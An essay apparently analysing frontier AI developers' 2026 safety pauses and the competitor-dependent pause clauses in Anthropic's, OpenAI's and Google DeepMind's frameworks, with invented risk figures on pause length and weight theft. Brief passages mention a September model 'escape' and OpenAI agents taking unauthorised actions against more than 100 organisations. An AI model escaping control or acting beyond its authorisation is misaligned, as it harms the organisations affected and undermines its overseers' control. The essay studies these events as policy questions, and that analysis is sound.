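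Some observers took the August announcement as a good sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, an analyst who writes about AI, was "very happy to see this", but said the details and follow-through would matter. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said in August that "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI had stopped training models it intended to sell and had delayed its largest RL run. After these steps, it is hard to argue that commercial pressure makes a security pause impossible.

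Critics noted that the repairs came after the damage. tbreak quotes Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, describing the August announcement as "safety by press release". She asked whether companies' promises are enough without government checks. The improvements after July did not prevent the September escape. At the time, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, wondered whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a "Band-Aid" and restart as soon as possible. OpenAI restarted within a week of that remark, although it had found and fixed real flaws in the meantime.

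The critics' case is strongest on detection, because a company cannot pause in response to incidents it has not noticed. After reviewing past activity, OpenAI had by October informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed its failure.

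OpenAI defends some learning from failure. In another case in 2026, it suspended internal use of a model when problems appeared, then restored limited access after testing its changes. IT Brief New Zealand quotes OpenAI as saying that tests before deployment remain essential but miss behaviour that appears only in use. This approach is sensible if the early failures stay inside the company, but the Hugging Face incident also harmed someone outside it.

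The Astra halt is an exception to the critics' description. OpenAI stopped work because of test results, within a day of reaching its conclusion and before any known harm by that model. It was also the pause most closely tied to a written threshold. The case suggests that a threshold set in advance can be useful even when the company decides what to do once it is reached. One case cannot establish that written thresholds make companies act sooner, especially as the Hugging Face attack less than a month earlier had given OpenAI strong reason to be careful.

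The reopenings provide weaker evidence, because each company decided for itself when its repairs were good enough, and outsiders learned of the reopenings late. The public heard about OpenAI's September pause five days after it began, and learned on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. If OpenAI had restarted too early, nobody outside the company could have objected in time. A court may eventually have some say, since California's attorney general asked in November for an order changing OpenAI's practices.

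## Why developers made the condition depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same. Yet in February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy made its main obligations to delay training depend on what competitors do. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps that condition, and Anthropic does not seem to have replaced it by the start of December.

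### Two lists instead of one

In 2025, Anthropic still called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 rewrite divides that commitment into a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and a list of what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

The security commitments on the first list are fairly modest. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now and pursue the security goals on its Roadmap. The second list includes security at about RAND's SL4, the level that should stop a state's standard operations. Anthropic promises to argue for the second list and set an example, but it "cannot commit to following" it unilaterally.

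According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy started with demanding requirements for future models, which the company could lower if competitors were careless. The new policy starts with lower requirements, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken any protection Anthropic already had. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the lower requirements.

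### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but a developer that is careful alone loses out. If one developer pauses to improve its protections while others continue with weak ones, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

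Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more practical account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years the old policy would require them to protect their models from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

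He also doubted such a pause would persuade anyone. There may be a long period in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. If the company paused during that period, he expected it to look alarmist and its rivals to raise money and hire more easily. Anthropic had been in this position over biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick capability tests, so it could not call the risk low, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

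Karnofsky thinks the old rule had mixed effects on security work. It made Anthropic build up its security staff and limit how fast data could leave its systems. But he worries that concentrating on protecting the model weights took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against most attacks. The next standard was so far off that staff could only try projects unlikely to succeed, or improve gradually and hope the deadline didn't arrive. He compares this to running five kilometres, where aiming for a personal record produces a better time than aiming for the world record.

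To show how hard the higher standards were to meet, Anthropic quoted RAND's 2024 assessment of SL5, but the level it moved to the industry list is SL4. The quotation doesn't show that a company could not reach SL4 by itself, which weakens this part of Anthropic's public case. Still, SL4 would also be slow and expensive to reach, and Anthropic's 2023 sketch of the next standard was closer to SL5.

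### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic kept some promises to delay. In Appendix A of version 3.4, Anthropic sets out three scenarios and what it will do in each:

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a "highly capable" model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
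| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

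Anthropic itself judges whether a scenario applies, and it expects that it will often have to use its best judgement because it lacks the information to be sure. Without clear or strong evidence about its competitors, it has no duty to delay under Appendix A. In the 2024 version of the policy, by contrast, doubt about a model's abilities counted against the company.

The scenarios also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival protects its model well while the other does not. Anthropic would not have to delay, because it is not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong measures. It would only have to try to copy the careful rival's cheaper improvements. Anthropic presumably intended this, since it thinks pausing alone would do harm in a close race with a careless developer, though this is also the situation in which many people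 would most want someone to stop.

"Highly capable" refers to automated AI research, so a model does not qualify just because it could help people make biological weapons, however badly the company protects it. In July 2026, Anthropic also clarified the threshold in a way that favours a later trigger. The company will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing.

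It is unclear whether Anthropic has since crossed the threshold for automated research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by mid-November but does not specify which part. If it was this threshold, the first two scenarios could already apply.

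Anthropic added a check on decisions to proceed because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Such decisions rely on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk from everyone else's. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Normally, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

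### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its otherwise firm requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

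The last condition is useful because it stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with very weak ones. Anthropic's exception in version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rival.

Google DeepMind qualifies its whole framework instead of adding an exception. It reasons that its protections will reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones, so whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. It does not specify how many others must do so, or what it would do if most but not all did. Meta has no such clause, though the word "uniquely" in its critical threshold may have a similar effect.

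All these clauses require a company to compare its safeguards with a rival's, and security safeguards are the hardest to compare. Anyone with an account can try to get past the filters on a rival's chatbot, but nobody outside the rival can test how well it guards its weights. This makes it harder for OpenAI to loosen its rules, because it would have trouble confirming that a competitor's security was worse than its own. Anthropic, however, can more easily avoid a delay, because it would have trouble finding strong evidence that a competitor's security was good.

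### Testing the argument with numbers

Anthropic's argument concerns total risk, and an example with invented figures can show when it holds. Suppose a careful developer's next model adds 3 points of risk if the company continues with its present protections, and 1 point if it pauses to improve them. Pausing removes 2 points of risk, so it lowers the total only if it raises the risk from rivals by less than 2 points.

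The length of the pause matters a great deal. Suppose pausing removes 2 points of risk, but the risk from a single rival rises by half a point each month because it gains customers, staff and influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. A six-week pause adds 0.75 points, so the total still falls by 1.25. After four months the benefit has gone. A two-year pause adds 12 points, six times what it removes. With four such rivals, the pause breaks even after only one month.

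Karnofsky was thinking of pauses that could last years, and given these figures he would be right to reject pauses that long. But the same figures support a pause of a few weeks, so a company can accept the collective-action argument and still have good reason to stop briefly on its own.

The example also assumes that the rival behaves the same way if the careful developer continues. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads other companies to race too. If continuing would hurry the rival enough to add 1 point of risk, a pause would also avoid that point, and the rival's gain from the pause would have to exceed 3 points to outweigh the benefit.

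To help settle which figures are realistic, one could compare rivals' behaviour before and after a pause to see whether they brought releases forward, enlarged their training runs or cut safety tests. One could also check whether customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, and whether governments took the danger more seriously.

So far there is little evidence. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That loss doesn't show that danger increased, because a rival that catches up may be just as careful. That summer's pauses are also hard to learn from, because every company was reacting to the same attack on Hugging Face.

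### Whether security is a special case

The argument against pausing unilaterally assumes that a developer that keeps scaling will keep its lead. If its security is poor, a rival can steal the model and take the lead anyway, without paying for training. To continue the example, suppose a stolen copy would add 3 points to the rival's risk, and better security would cut the chance of theft from 30 percent to 5 percent. The expected risk from theft falls from 0.9 points to 0.15, so the pause reduces total risk by 2.75 points instead of 2. The break-even point moves from four months to five and a half.

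Staying ahead with poor security may achieve nothing against a foreign state that is trying to steal the model weights. This makes a security pause easier to justify than a pause for some other safeguard, but only when the rival would steal. An American competitor that would never break into Anthropic's servers still gains from every week Anthropic pauses.

Security can also be a collective problem. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has a 20 percent chance of losing a copy this year. The chance that somebody steals at least one is about 49 percent. If one developer cuts its own chance to 5 percent, the overall chance falls only to 39 percent, and a thief who can choose will pick one of the other two. If all three make the same cut, it falls to 14 percent. A developer with a clear lead is in a different position, because nobody else has an equally good model to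 steal. Appendix A similarly holds Anthropic to a higher standard if the company is ahead.

### Was it better to drop the promise?

GovAI considers three options Anthropic had. It could keep its promise and pause, falling behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the exception for careless rivals when the time came, which would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone and publish more about the dangers instead. GovAI prefers the third option, although it first reacted to the rewrite rather negatively.

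They still think the change has drawbacks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not provoke the same reaction. A real pause could also have credibly signaled danger and led others to act. Other companies may use Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return.

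Critics on LessWrong were angrier about how Anthropic had described the old policy. One commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that some had said the company was ready to pause if it could not keep out state hackers.

Karnofsky replies that a rule protects nobody if everyone expects the company to abandon it. He did not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he thought it better to change the rule early and on principle than at the last moment, when it had become inconvenient. He also argues that the old rule put pressure on the company mostly because missing a public goal would be embarrassing, and that the new goals keep that pressure.

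GovAI and Karnofsky have the stronger argument if the alternative really was a promise that Anthropic would break. Governments can at least see from an honest, limited promise that they can't leave the problem to the companies. But this helps only if people can see how far a company falls short of the standard it recommends. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets that standard, but it has kept most of the evidence on the security of its model weights private.

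GovAI makes another criticism that is harder to answer. It argues that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation, and that it could have made some easy commitments on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Mowshowitz lists the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objections to the rewrite and to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin thought the bill would override much state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied at length, pointing to Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and to the delay of Mythos.

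### A delay that Anthropic took alone

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". It proposed independent evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace, and cooperation between countries.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei described this as a precaution, not a response to any incident. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security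 issues in its internal systems.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety and security were still inadequate in January, and that smaller-scale research continued. Unlike the summer's halts, this delay postponed pretraining itself, partly to prevent theft of the weights. It resembles what Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required, though the company set the standard and the length of the delay.

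The delay counts against the strongest version of the collective-action argument, because a company gave up time for the sake of security without asking its rivals to do the same. But it fits the weaker version quite well. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A six-week delay shortens a lead of that size without eliminating it. Nobody has yet volunteered for a delay of years, which is what Karnofsky had in mind.

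Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter, points out that no outsider saw the original date or will see the day training starts. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also warned investors there that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the November announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because an index provider added the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy.

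### Ways for developers to stop together

If companies avoid pausing because their rivals won't pause, an obvious remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to agree on standards of evidence so that they do not compete by lowering those standards. Until governments act, auditors and standards organisations could do some of this work by agreement with the companies.

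Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay. According to Mynavi News, one of his five principles for legislation would let the authorities halt the training or deployment of a model that is too capable for its safety and security. That would restore the original condition, but a regulator would apply it instead of the company. Another principle would require companies to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, which partly answers the complaints about the draft bill.

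An American law would not bind a Chinese developer, but Amodei's estimate that American developers lead by six to twelve months suggests they have some room to wait. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Even if each wait delayed them by its full length, which it would not, they could wait two to six times before a rival that never waited caught up. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, with exemptions for security and safety research. The capability limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed would also apply to every company.

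Governments could also shorten pauses by taking on the vetting and counterintelligence that companies can't do alone, and by funding security designs that every developer can use. In the invented example, cutting a two-year security project to six months would reduce the rival's gain from 12 points to 3. That is slightly more than the 2.75 points the pause saves, so a developer might still want its rivals to stop too.

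Any agreement to stop together would need verification, because a company that secretly kept training would gain from everyone else's restraint. Independent evaluators with employee-level access could compare a company's claims with its training schedule and check whether it was doing the promised security work. Amodei conceded in September that Anthropic's own reports cannot provide this verification, since "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators, and each evaluator with access to sensitive systems is one more person a thief could bribe or impersonate.

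A credible agreement would also reduce the security each developer needs because, as Anthropic notes, members would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If the agreement included the countries with the most capable spies, the attackers who are hardest to stop would have less reason to attack. Developers would still have to keep out criminals, states that had not joined, and any member that cheated.
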